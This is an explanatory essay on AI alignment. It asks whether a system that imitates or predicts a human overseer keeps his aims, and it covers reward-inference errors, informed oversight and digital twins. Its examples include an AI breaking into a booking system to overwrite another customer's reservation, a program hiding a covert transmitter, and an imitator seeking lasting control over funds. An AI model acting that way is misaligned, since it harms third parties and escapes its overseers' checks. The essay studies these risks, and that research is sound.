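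A trained network is unlikely to learn anything so perverse. A mild form of perfect success is much more likely, because it only requires treating one of Hugh's mistakes as a preference. If Hugh tends to overrate plans written in a confident tone, the predictor may model him as valuing confidence. The simulated Hugh would then still make the mistake after three hours of thought, while the real Hugh might notice it in ten minutes.

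The predictor also has ratings for only some cases. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists handle a similar problem. A statistical summary of past behaviour can predict a policy's effect if the policy has varied enough. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation, so its past data are little help in predicting the effect of a much lower tax. Economists instead estimated what Danish car owners want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. Modelling Hugh's aims could similarly help a predictor with unprecedented cases, even if nobody asked for such a model.

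Even someone with known aims can be unpredictable in such cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to get the best average outcome. The AI has exact figures for how often each treatment works and for patients' blood pressure when that treatment works. The question is which treatment it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at the better level.

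Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that agree on everything observed so far. Before the new drug, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. For patients on the drug, the equations for one set of beliefs give success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, so the AI would choose treatment 1. The equations for the other set give 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1, so it would choose treatment 0.

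The paper also gives an exact condition for ruling a choice out. In this example, the smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have over treatment 0 is

$$P_1(\text{better pressure, success}) + P_0(\text{better pressure, failure}) - 1,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the proportions observed under each treatment. The numbers are 0.4 and 0.2, which gives −0.4. An observer could rule out treatment 0 only if this were above zero, which requires most patients to have had the better blood pressure already. For Hugh, this means that a simulated reasoner with exactly his aims could still give different ratings because it had different beliefs about causes. Ratings from familiar cases would not expose the difference.

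### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that a similar ambiguity could make imitation dangerous. The argument has three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should come to approximate the process that produces them, and that process includes planning.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
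3. It might therefore plan towards aims that differ from the human's, and would be likely to seek things that help with almost any aim, such as resources.

Krueger's example is a human who plans over a limited number of time steps and a model that learns the planning without the limit. Suppose Hugh counts the benefits of a project over five years and ignores anything later, while the fitted model counts them all. If $b_t$ is the benefit in year $t$, their scores are

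$$V_{\text{Hugh}} = \sum_{t=1}^{5} b_t, \qquad V_{\text{model}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} b_t.$$

Every project Hugh has rated so far ended within five years, so the two scores have always been equal and the model fits perfectly. Now Arthur considers two new projects. Project A brings a benefit of 10 a year for five years. Project B brings nothing for five years and then 1 a year for 1,000 years.

| | Hugh's score | Model's score |
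|---|---|---|
| Project A | 50 | 50 |
| Project B | 0 | 1,000 |

Hugh would choose A, but Arthur relies on the model and chooses B. The model would rank B above any five-year project worth less than 1,000. It would also assign an enormous value to lasting control over the charity's money, because that control would keep producing benefits for centuries.

Whether the model is wrong depends on why Hugh stops at five years, and his past ratings fit two explanations. If he doesn't care about later benefits, the limit is part of his reward and the model has the wrong aims. If he just doesn't think that far ahead, the limit is part of his planner, and after several hours of thought he might prefer B himself. In that case the model would be closer to his considered judgement than his quick ratings are.

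Krueger was uncertain how much the problem matters, partly because the approximation may be good enough for its mistakes to be harmless, and partly because builders could restrict the model to prevent planning-like solutions. For instance, Hugh's builders could impose a five-year limit, but only if they already knew he had one.

Dragan describes a related way the same danger could arise. If a model has learned to plan by predicting people, later training could lead it to use that ability to pursue some other goal that produces good behaviour in training.

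### What more data would rule out

Cohen and Hutter published a reply to Krueger in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They read Krueger as arguing that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may adopt the simpler idea wherever both fit the data. They mainly object that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that a model that behaves like a human in most contexts but plans perfectly in a few would be more complicated than one that always behaves like a human.

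Cohen and Hutter add that nobody could assemble a data set of only perfectly planned actions, because people can't recognise them. They also repeat that no human has ever behaved like a planner that takes over the world first.

A calculation shows how well this works for the horizon example. Suppose stating the five-year limit adds 10 bits to the description of Hugh. The unlimited planner then starts out $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as probable. Each observed choice multiplies the odds in favour of the limit by

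$$\frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{limit})}{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{no limit})}.$$

This ratio is 1 for every project that ends within five years, so even a million of them would not change the odds. Suppose the two explanations predict opposite choices between A and B, and each gives its prediction a 99% probability. Seeing Hugh choose A once then multiplies the odds in favour of the limited planner by 99. A second such choice raises the combined factor to 9,801, which makes the limited planner the more likely explanation.

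Cohen and Hutter's reply has no force unless the data include long projects, but a few are enough to make it strong. It also works best against large differences. A model with a six-year limit would fit both of these choices, and only a case decided by the sixth year would expose it. The data are therefore likely to eliminate a planner that wants to control everything for 1,000 years long before they eliminate one whose aims are slightly off.

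Cohen and Hutter also consider the worry that a system might settle on the wrong one of two very similar explanations. They answer that training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so it will probably make any small change that improves the fit. This answer, too, applies only where the two explanations fit the data differently.

A neural network predictor adds a further difficulty, because it doesn't start with a list of finished explanations and eliminate them. Its learning often seems to involve sudden general insights, with memorised exceptions in between. It might learn that people plan before it learns that they plan only a few years ahead, with particular habits and restrictions. Until it learned the second part, it would contain a planner without human limits. This is speculative, and it would be dangerous only if somebody used the network during that time. But if the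 data never showed Hugh's limits, the network would continue to contain such a planner.

The calculation also assumed that one of the candidates was an accurate model of Hugh. Bayesian prediction weighs candidate explanations by their starting probability and how well they fit, and it usually converges on exact imitation only if the true explanation is among them. A network too small to contain a brain can't include that explanation. Larger networks may be able to, but a brain's description is so long that its starting probability would be tiny.

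Suppose an exact description of Hugh were a trillion bits longer than a rough substitute. The evidence would have to favour the exact description by a trillion bits to outweigh its extra length. If Hugh gives ratings to two decimal places, each rating would favour the exact description by fewer than 7 bits, even over a substitute that guessed at random. Hugh would therefore have to supply more than 140 billion ratings.

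This makes exact imitation look hopeless, but ratings don't depend on every detail of a brain. A predictor can also learn most of what it needs to know about human thinking from other people's writing, so it only has to learn Hugh's peculiarities from Hugh. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect some differences between the simulation and Hugh, but less reason to expect large ones. It doesn't address how much difference Hugh could tolerate.

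Small remaining uncertainties can still matter when another process searches for high scores. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines a common way of training language models, which rewards high scores but penalises a model for moving too far from a trusted predictor. When a Bayesian predictor is unsure what its human would do, it gives some probability to actions the human would never take. The trained system can exploit this while staying close to the predictor. Arthur's search for high ratings could similarly favour actions the predictor is unsure about. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. For Arthur, that would mean asking Hugh about project B before starting it.

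### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. Most methods avoid Mindermann and Armstrong's problem by assuming a particular planner. The standard assumption is noisy rationality, where people choose better actions more often than worse ones. Since no such assumption is exactly right, researchers have studied how much a small error in the assumption distorts the inferred reward.

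Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known rewards and known biases, because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one. One of their simulated people counts rewards equally up to a fixed horizon and ignores everything later, like Hugh with his five-year limit. In one test, this person walks to a small nearby reward instead of a larger one further away. Someone who assumes the person is noisily rational would conclude that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one, although the person never considered the larger one.

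Errors like this could make the inferred reward worse than the researchers' initial guess. But getting the type of bias right often helped a great deal, even when its size was wrong. Treating a sharp cut-off as a gradual loss of interest in the future still worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people's aims can be easier to infer. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so the behaviour supplied only 0.004 of the 1.39 units of information needed to identify the reward. The behaviour of a driver who planned three steps ahead supplied 0.696 units, because this driver sometimes left the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high. By the same reasoning, a sensible overseer may reveal little about his aims when almost any reasonable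 aims would lead to the same rating.

Mathematical results differ on how much small errors in a model of a person matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that the model can be as close as one likes to the real person in every situation and still lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, and they consider it unlikely in practice.

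They also proved a more hopeful result. It requires, roughly, that an action which loses appeal as some part of the reward grows does not regain it as that part grows further. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\bigr],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ is from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$, and $c$ measures how strongly the requirement holds. Under these conditions, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

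In one test, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily. But the unknown reward was just a single number, the position of the landing pad, and Hugh's aims are much richer.

The guarantee is also weaker for people who plan far ahead. Hong and colleagues give an upper limit on the behavioural gap caused by an error in the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With two possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is about 0.16 when a factor of 0.50 is mistaken for 0.49. When 0.99 is mistaken for 0.98, the limit is 200, which is too loose to be useful.

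Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure the distance between rewards. If $\epsilon$ is tiny, the rewards $\epsilon R$ and $-\epsilon R$ are numerically close and a noisily rational person would behave almost identically under either, but they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two rewards rank the available policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. They proved that, by this measure, the standard noisy models can't guarantee any error bound below 1 when observed behaviour is even slightly off.

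They found that misjudging how noisy a person's choices are doesn't affect the ranking, but any error in the discount factor removes the guarantee that the distance will stay below 0.5. This is because behaviour can't reveal bonuses that are cancelled by later penalties. Suppose a person gets a bonus of 950 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is worth 950 on entry, so the two cancel and the person's choices are unaffected. With a factor of 0.96, the penalty is worth 960, so visiting the room brings a net loss of 10. Since the bonuses could be any size, the amount left over from using the wrong factor could outweigh everything the person really wants.

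These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid them, provided that the true reward is still allowed. But people's discounting may be even harder to handle than a wrong constant. Evidence from psychology suggests that people discount the near future steeply and the distant future more gently. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that when people discount this way, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to identify the best policy.

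Newer work either tries to avoid assuming a planner or limits how wrong the assumed planner can be. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples. The examples must have known rewards, so the normative assumptions come from the labels.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more encouraging result for a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective. An agent that optimizes the inferred reward does about as well in new environments as the demonstrator would, apart from the usual error from limited data. But the proof assumes that some reward close to the true one explains everything the demonstrator does in every environment. Hugh's five-year limit could break this assumption, because there may be no small change to his reward that explains why he ignores a benefit that lasts 1,000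 years.

Ratings also have biases. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only a successful booking and approves. Dragan also notes that a little persuasion may be useful in training and earn approval, so a model may never learn that people object to a lot of it.

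As a remedy, Dragan suggests that a system keep track of many possible reward functions instead of settling on one. With project B, such a system would detect that Hugh's ratings do not determine the value of distant benefits, and it could ask him. It would not detect any uncertainty about the restaurant booking, because it would treat the user's approval as clear evidence that the booking was fine.

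## How close an imitation must be to keep the human's aims

The simulated Hugh will almost certainly differ from the real one somewhere, so it matters how different he can be and still have the real Hugh's aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky took up this question in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano proposed building a strong system out of many imitated people. Each works for about a day on a small piece of a problem, a new system learns to imitate the whole group, and copies of that system form the next group. Yudkowsky published his criticisms with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

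Yudkowsky and Christiano both think an exact copy of Hugh, the human overseer, would avoid the usual dangers. A copy that makes the same choices as Hugh in every possible situation has his aims, and nobody has to write them down or separate them from his mistakes. The copy would also have his faults, but Yudkowsky would accept that in a copy of some people. He names Christiano as someone he would more or less trust with the keys to the universe.

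Arthur, though, searches for the action that the copy rates highest, and Yudkowsky expects trouble from systems that maximise a human's approval. Even if the copy judged exactly as the human would, the action it rated highest might have a flaw that it missed.

### The cube solver with a transmitter

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a developer trains an AI to write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can easily score the program by running it on scrambled cubes and counting the moves. But if the program also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals, it gets the same score, because it solves every cube just as well.

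Here X is solving the cube and Y is the hidden signals. The developer wants a program made only for X, but can only write a score for X. A score for whether the program does anything else would have to cover every possible Y, including those nobody has thought of. Developers who don't care about safety can skip this work. Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties of this kind would together add about two years to a careful team's work.

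Christiano adds that the signals might arise because optimising an AI only for X can produce one that also has Y as a goal of its own, and its actions then serve both.

Exact imitation of a human programmer avoids the problem. If Hugh would never hide a transmitter in a cube solver, neither would his copy, so nobody needs to test for one. Arthur gets less protection because he searches for programs and a simulated Hugh only rates them. If the search turned up the program with the transmitter, even an exactly simulated Hugh would rate it highly unless he happened to notice the signals during his hours of thought.

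### Three kinds of inexactness

Yudkowsky thinks that how quickly the protection disappears depends on the kind of error. When an imitation's outputs are a small numerical distance from the human's, he expects the protection to disappear very fast if something clever chooses the differences. For example, two programs can differ by a few dozen characters in ten thousand, and those characters can be the transmitter.

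A rating leaves less room for mischief because it is a single number. Suppose the predicted rating is never more than $\delta$ away from Hugh's. Arthur's choice $a^*$ might be overrated by $\delta$ and the best action underrated by $\delta$, so

$$R(a^*) \ge \max_a R(a) - 2\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.02$, Arthur's choice is at most 0.04 worse than the best one by Hugh's considered rating. This guarantee requires the gap to be at most $\delta$ for every action Arthur compares, including strange ones. Developers can measure only the average gap, and a small average does not provide the same guarantee.

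Yudkowsky is much happier with an imitation that behaves exactly like Christiano but five IQ points dumber. Being a little slower wouldn't give the imitation a reason to hide a transmitter. A slower Hugh might forget that his mailbox contains the donors' bank details and underestimate how important it is to change the password. This could harm the donors, but he would still be trying to protect them. Yudkowsky requires that the imitation make only this kind of error and that the developers know this. Training for accuracy doesn't meet that condition, because it removes the errors that reduce accuracy most, and the remaining errors could be in what Hugh cares about.

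He gives no credit to an imitation whose only qualification is that human judges can't tell it from a person, because it could have any property the judges can't detect. For the same reason, he doesn't think people could make an untrusted superintelligence safe by reading its output.

A more discerning judge, such as the AI called Eva in Christiano's imitation game, would require a closer imitation. But Yudkowsky objected that such a judge must be at least as smart as the imitator, and that somebody must already have reason to trust it. He later thought he might see a way to train exact imitations with a judge, but he expected the same method to fail for imperfect ones.

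### Imitating Hugh may take more than Hugh

A very close imitation would meet these objections, but Yudkowsky thinks only a very powerful system could produce one. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. People are far smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, a system that imitated Hugh almost perfectly would need all his abilities as well as its own, and would probably be smarter than any human.

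If developers wait for a system powerful enough to imitate people exactly, other dangerous systems will probably be built first, and the imitator will itself be a dangerous system whose aims nobody has checked. If they use a weaker system, the imitation will be less exact and may not keep the human's aims.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky extended the argument to language models. A person listing large numbers with their prime factors can pick the primes first and multiply them. A model that reads the product first must factor it to predict what comes next, which is far harder. Similarly, an actress who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make is less error-prone than you. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that a system good at it would be unlikely to think as humans do.

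Commenters accepted part of this. Training on prediction does continue to reward improvement after a model reaches human level, but this fact about the task doesn't determine how far any particular model gets or what goes on inside it. Arthur's predictor also has an easier job than predicting every word, because it only has to get Hugh's rating right, and most of his arithmetic slips and odd turns of phrase don't affect the rating.

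In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen proposed recording what a household of people do at a computer, training a program to imitate them, and running many fast copies to stop others from building dangerous AI. He disputed that imitation is harder than building a dangerous goal-directed system, and thought the two looked about equally hard. An imitator has to model a few people, including their model of the world, while a system that plans to take over the world has to model the world, including the people in it.

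In the comments, Wei Dai replied to Cohen that a goal-directed system needs to model people only in as much detail as its task requires. An imitator must also reproduce their biases and stray memories, because nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. Dai added that systems trained on rewards had reached human level in multiplayer video games before systems trained to imitate human players had.

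Cohen expected an imperfect imitator to get such quirks wrong more often than anything important, because a person's behaviour at work depends mainly on the task and on how humans generally approach it. If he is right, ordinary training errors would often resemble the five missing IQ points, and the imitation could be useful well before it was exact. Neither of them had measurements to settle this.

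### Inspecting the system's thinking

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that his plan had never relied on it to solve the X-and-only-X problem. He relied instead on a smarter overseer that can examine how the weaker system thinks, an approach he calls informed oversight. For example, the system could share its internal weights with a second model that explains what the system is doing. The overseer of the cube solver would then learn about the signals from the process that planned them, rather than having to find them in the finished program.

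This would catch bad actions, but developers also need to know what the system would do in situations that haven't come up. Christiano would search for situations where it was most likely to behave badly, try to prove that it wouldn't, or try to understand its internals well enough to see why it wouldn't. With both parts, he could accept imitations that "mess up all over the place", because their mistakes would make them less useful but not dangerous. He considered both hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

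An overseer that is smarter than an agent may still be unable to judge the agent's work. *Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, a site that explained alignment research, describes an agent A that produces work $y$ and gets a score $B(y)$ from a stronger agent B. B cares about the work's real value, $U(y)$. If B's score is as good an estimate of that value as A could make, A does best by doing good work. But A may know things about its work that B can't find out. For example, if A multiplies two large primes and B sees only the product, B may never recover the factors, even if B is much smarter.

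The LessWrong page on *informed oversight* considers letting B see A's thoughts as well as its work. B then has all of A's information, but it needs to understand how A's mind is organised. Checking each piece separately isn't enough. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of declaring a network safe because no single neuron could be deceptive, even though deception would arise from how the neurons interact.

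Christiano expected to get the smarter overseer from the previous round of his scheme, since many copies of a trusted system working together could be smarter than the one new system they were checking. Yudkowsky doubted that the group would inherit its members' good intentions. If thousands of decent people each carry out one step of a calculation that none of them understands, their decency doesn't affect what the calculation is for. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for a newsletter, was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for interpreting networks, but much less optimistic if they needed other techniques such as verification.

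In Arthur's case, the simulated Hugh can't be the inspector, because his own aims need checking. The inspector would have to be the real Hugh with good tools, or an earlier system that the real Hugh already had reason to trust.

### What accurate prediction guarantees

Without such tools, developers must rely mainly on the imitator's record of predictions. A good record limits how often an imitator can do things its human never would. The standard measure of this record is log loss. Each time the human acts, the imitator's loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to that act. Even a perfect imitator has some loss, because people are partly unpredictable. The excess over this minimum, measured in nats, shows how far the imitator falls short.

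In a given situation, let $p(a)$ be the probability that the human takes act $a$, and $q(a)$ the probability that the imitator takes it. The average excess loss is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Let $\beta$ be the total probability that the imitator gives to acts the human would never take. This leaves $1-\beta$ for everything the human might do. The imitator's loss is smallest if it divides this remainder in the same proportions as the human, so that $q(a) = (1-\beta)\,p(a)$. Its excess loss is then exactly $-\ln(1-\beta)$, and any other division makes it larger. Therefore

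$$\varepsilon \ge -\ln(1-\beta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta \le 1 - \exp(-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon.$$

The same limit applies to averages over many decisions. If the average excess is 0.0001 nats per decision, the imitation could take about 100 actions over a million decisions that the human would never take.

A real imitator would probably commit fewer than a hundred such acts, because much of its excess loss would come from getting the proportions of ordinary acts slightly wrong. But the limit doesn't account for how harmful the acts are. They could be odd greetings or transfers from the charity's account to the stranger's.

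The limit holds only in situations like those in which the developers measured the loss. If an imitator acts for a long time, its own actions may also lead it into unfamiliar situations.

Arthur faces a further difficulty because he takes the action his predictor scores highest, while an imitator picks actions at random according to a prediction. Suppose Arthur's predictor badly overrates one action in 10,000. If he compares 10,000 independently drawn actions before each decision, there is a 63% chance that at least one is badly overrated, and he will take it if nothing else scores higher. An error that an imitator would make once in 10,000 decisions could then affect more than half of Arthur's.

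Rare faults also take many comparisons to find by testing. Yudkowsky considers a system that puts one millionth of its probability on harmful messages. Each comparison with a real person's message shifts the odds towards an honest rival by about one part in a million. After a million comparisons the odds favour the rival by only 2.7 to 1, and reaching 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. He doubles this to 14 million to allow for dishonest systems whose odds improve through lucky bets. If each comparison needs a person to think for a day, that is about 38,000 years of thinking. Christiano guessed that cleverer methods could need only a small fixed number of comparisons per bad system, but he didn't give such a method there.

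Cohen's design in *Just Imitate Humans?* extends the guarantee to some new situations. His imitator considers many possible models of the household and hands the decision to the real people whenever it expects to learn more than a set amount from their answer. If it expects to learn less than $g$ and gives the true model a probability of $w$, its excess loss is below $g/w$. With $g = 0.0001$ and $w = 0.5$, the excess is below 0.0002. With the same $g$ and $w = 0.001$, the bound rises to 0.1, which would allow almost one act in ten to be something the household would never do. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the imitator gives the true model a reasonably high probability, and nobody can promise that it will for a human brain.

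### Are human minds too fragile to copy?

*Human Minds are Fragile* argues that small changes to a brain can turn someone into a different person. If so, even a tiny error in an imitation might matter. According to the essay, removing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, makes people extreme utilitarians, and a little magnetic tampering with the amygdala can produce a would-be serial killer. It concludes that a working description of a human brain may be as hard to get right as a description of human values.

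Commenters questioned the evidence. Amygdala damage may be common among serial killers, but this doesn't mean most people with the damage become killers. Magnetic stimulation can make a finger twitch or briefly stop someone from speaking, but these effects are much smaller than a change in character. One commenter, who agreed that brains are fragile, noted that researchers are still poor at predicting what a particular injury will do to a particular person.

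Christiano replied in the same discussion that this fragility, if real, would make a person easier to specify, because a simulation with a serious fault makes bad predictions and observations of the real person quickly rule it out. Suppose that on one decision in 100, a damaged model of Hugh chooses at random between two options when the real Hugh would have no doubt. A thousand decisions would include about ten of these, and each would halve the model's odds against an accurate rival, so its odds would fall by a factor of about 1,000.

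This is a good answer for damage that affects everyday behaviour, the kind the essay describes. It doesn't help with differences that don't show up in the observed decisions, but it means a large change of character would usually have to be confined to rare situations to go unnoticed.

Christiano also thought that the model of the human could be less exact if people used it to recommend actions, such as "when the time comes, ask people", rather than as a complete definition of what is good. *Approval directed agents* similarly claims that an agent with the right overseer can reason incorrectly about that overseer and probably still fail gracefully. Christiano wrote in an essay on Arbital that a system needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that they would object to being killed.

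A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique describes testing this idea with Christiano by imagining people who work as assistants to aliens and try their best to be helpful, accept correction and avoid catastrophes. The commenter at first worried that avoiding catastrophes would require knowing countless details of alien life, but later became more hopeful because there are fairly few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognise in advance. This suggests that an imitation could be far from exact and still avoid the worst outcomes, though Hugh, like the aliens, might have many smaller complaints.

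### Moderate errors about values

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen gave four reasons to think that an imitator's moderate errors about human values would not be disastrous. He made an exception if a separate optimiser with its own goals forms inside the imitator.

One reason an imitator is unlikely to conceal its errors deliberately is that it would not know about them. To know how its values differed from real people's, it would need an accurate model of real people as well as its own faulty one. The accurate model alone would be simpler and would predict better, so training should favour it. This applies to a simulated Hugh as much as to Cohen's household.

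He also argued that indifference to human life would take a much larger error in an imitator than in a system trained to pursue a goal. The goal-trained system may ignore human life because nobody put it in the goal, but a model of a person would have to be extremely inaccurate to ignore it completely. With small or moderate errors, Hugh's simulation might be somewhat too casual about locking him out, but it would still care whether he lived.

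Cohen also thinks operators would keep control because they could reward the imitated people for doing reasonable tasks. If everyone were fairly content, only an imitation very unlike a human would organise a rebellion against its own interests. This argument doesn't apply well to Arthur, because the Hugh it simulates has no job to enjoy or lose.

Cohen's last reason is that imitations would optimise as lazily as people do, an argument he later made with Hutter. It applies to the simulated Hugh but not to Arthur's search for highly rated actions.

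Dai was not fully persuaded, arguing that a safe imitation would have to model human values accurately, while a dangerous system could manage with a rough idea of them, so dangerous systems might still be built first. Dai also asked whether imitations that managed other imitations might develop ambitions to reshape the world. Cohen considered these worries minor compared with the usual risks from AI, and did not expect imitations of well-adjusted people to kill everyone, however strange their situation became.

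### Recognising cats and designing the perfect cat

Much of the fear of small errors comes from the idea of value fragility. If two sets of values differ slightly and something optimises extremely hard for one, the result may be almost worthless by the standards of the other. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts this for systems that pursue long-term outcomes, but argues that motives for accepting or rejecting particular actions can tolerate more error.

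He compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. If the first is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second may be safe too, as long as the two concepts also agree in the new situations it meets. People's ideas of honesty also vary, so Bob and Sally might disagree about some far-fetched cases, but you could reasonably trust both of them in most unusual situations.

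Carlsmith's other comparison is with pictures of cats. An image classifier with a slightly strange concept of a cat can still recognise most new cats. But a search for the most catlike image possible will find whatever best fits that concept, so the strangeness is much more likely to show. Current image models produce a fairly normal cat when asked for the most catlike image, but Carlsmith leans towards a stricter test, which would search directly for the image that a network rates most likely to be a cat.

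Rating a single action seems more like recognising a cat than designing one. When the stranger logs in, Arthur might consider only three options: changing the password, phoning Hugh or doing nothing. A slightly inaccurate simulation of Hugh could judge these well enough. But Arthur takes the highest-rated action, so the more options he generates, the more his task resembles designing the perfect cat.

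Carlsmith points out that honest people usually rule out dishonest actions and then choose on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Arthur could do something similar by choosing at random among actions with a predicted rating above 0.8. If 500 of his 10,000 options passed and one of them was badly overrated, he would pick it one time in 500, whereas under his usual rule he would pick it whenever it had the top score. But by choosing at random, he would often pass over the best action.

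He would lose much of this protection if he chose among the actions that passed by how well they served some other goal. If he wanted to raise as much money for the charity as possible, his search would favour any profitable action that the simulated Hugh wrongly let through. Carlsmith discusses this danger as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and thinks it is worst when a system has very many ways to achieve its goal.

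Carlsmith also argues that even a system seeking the most schmonest action possible might act oddly but not dangerously. Power helps bring about almost any long-term outcome, but it does little to make a single action more honest. He knows of arguments that long-term values are fragile, but of none showing that slightly wrong standards for rejecting actions would probably lead a system to seize power. Any such argument would also have to account for how machine learning systems already cope fairly well with unfamiliar inputs. He still thinks relying on powerful AIs with alien motives would be extremely dangerous.

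How much of this applies to Arthur depends on what Hugh rates. If Hugh asks whether an action was honest and whether Arthur had permission, a small error in the simulation can't grow much. But Hugh may also rate actions by their consequences, and if the simulated Hugh lacked the real one's five-year limit, Arthur would be optimising for a very long-term outcome one rating at a time.

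## How faithfully language models now simulate particular people

Researchers can now partly measure how an imitation of a person goes wrong, which Cohen and Dai could only guess at. They use digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as one particular person would. A twin is far cruder than the simulated Hugh that Arthur's predictor might contain, but researchers can put the same question to the twin and the real person and compare the answers.

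### Building and scoring a twin

The usual way to build a twin is to put information about a person in a language model's prompt and tell the model to answer as that person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The model received a person's whole transcript, which averaged 6,491 words, before answering as that person.

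Others start from survey answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) describes twins based on people's answers to a Dutch panel survey before 2023 and tested against the same people's later answers. A twin can also draw on recordings of someone's conversations. Some teams also fine-tune the model, training it further on people's answers.

The twin and the person then answer the same new questions. For categorical answers, researchers usually count how often the two agree. For answers on a scale, accuracy is one minus the gap between the two answers divided by the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.83. Researchers can also correlate the twins' answers with the people's on each question. This correlation is high only if the twins of people who gave high answers also gave high answers.

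In the 2024 study by Park and colleagues, twins running on GPT-4o matched 68.9% of a person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers also had participants retake the survey two weeks later. The participants matched 81.3% of their earlier answers, which made the twins about 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

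In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study. They switched to Claude Opus 5.5, gave it each person's other survey answers along with the interview, and dropped questions that nearly repeated the interviewer's. The twins now matched 72.8% of people's answers, while the people themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later. By that measure, the twins were about 92% as accurate as the people.

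Retest consistency is a sensible ceiling on a simulation's accuracy because a person's two answers often differ for trivial reasons, such as misreading a question or choosing arbitrarily between neighbouring options. Knowing the person's aims would not help predict these differences. The two weeks between tests are also short enough that few attitudes should change.

A twin can match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time, more or less at random, will give the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, but a twin that always says yes will match them 80% of the time. A twin could therefore reach the ceiling set by the person's own consistency partly by being steadier than the person.

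### The average-answer problem

In the revised study, giving the most common answer to every question would match 59.3% of people's answers. A twin that received only a person's demographic details and politics did barely better, at 60.4%. The twins with full information scored 72.8%, about two thirds of the way from the 59.3% baseline to people's own consistency, which is a good result but more modest than 92% suggests.

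Suppose Ann, Ben, Cleo and Hugh each rate two things Arthur might do when a stranger logs in, on a scale from 0 to 10. He could change the password or phone first. One predictor gives everybody the group's average ratings. Another gets every difference between ratings right, but its ratings are all 2 points too low. Each cell shows the rating for changing the password, then the rating for phoning first.

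| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Hugh | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 | 4, 6 | |
| Average for everybody | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 7, 6 | 92.5% |
| Right differences, 2 points low | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 2, 4 | 80% |

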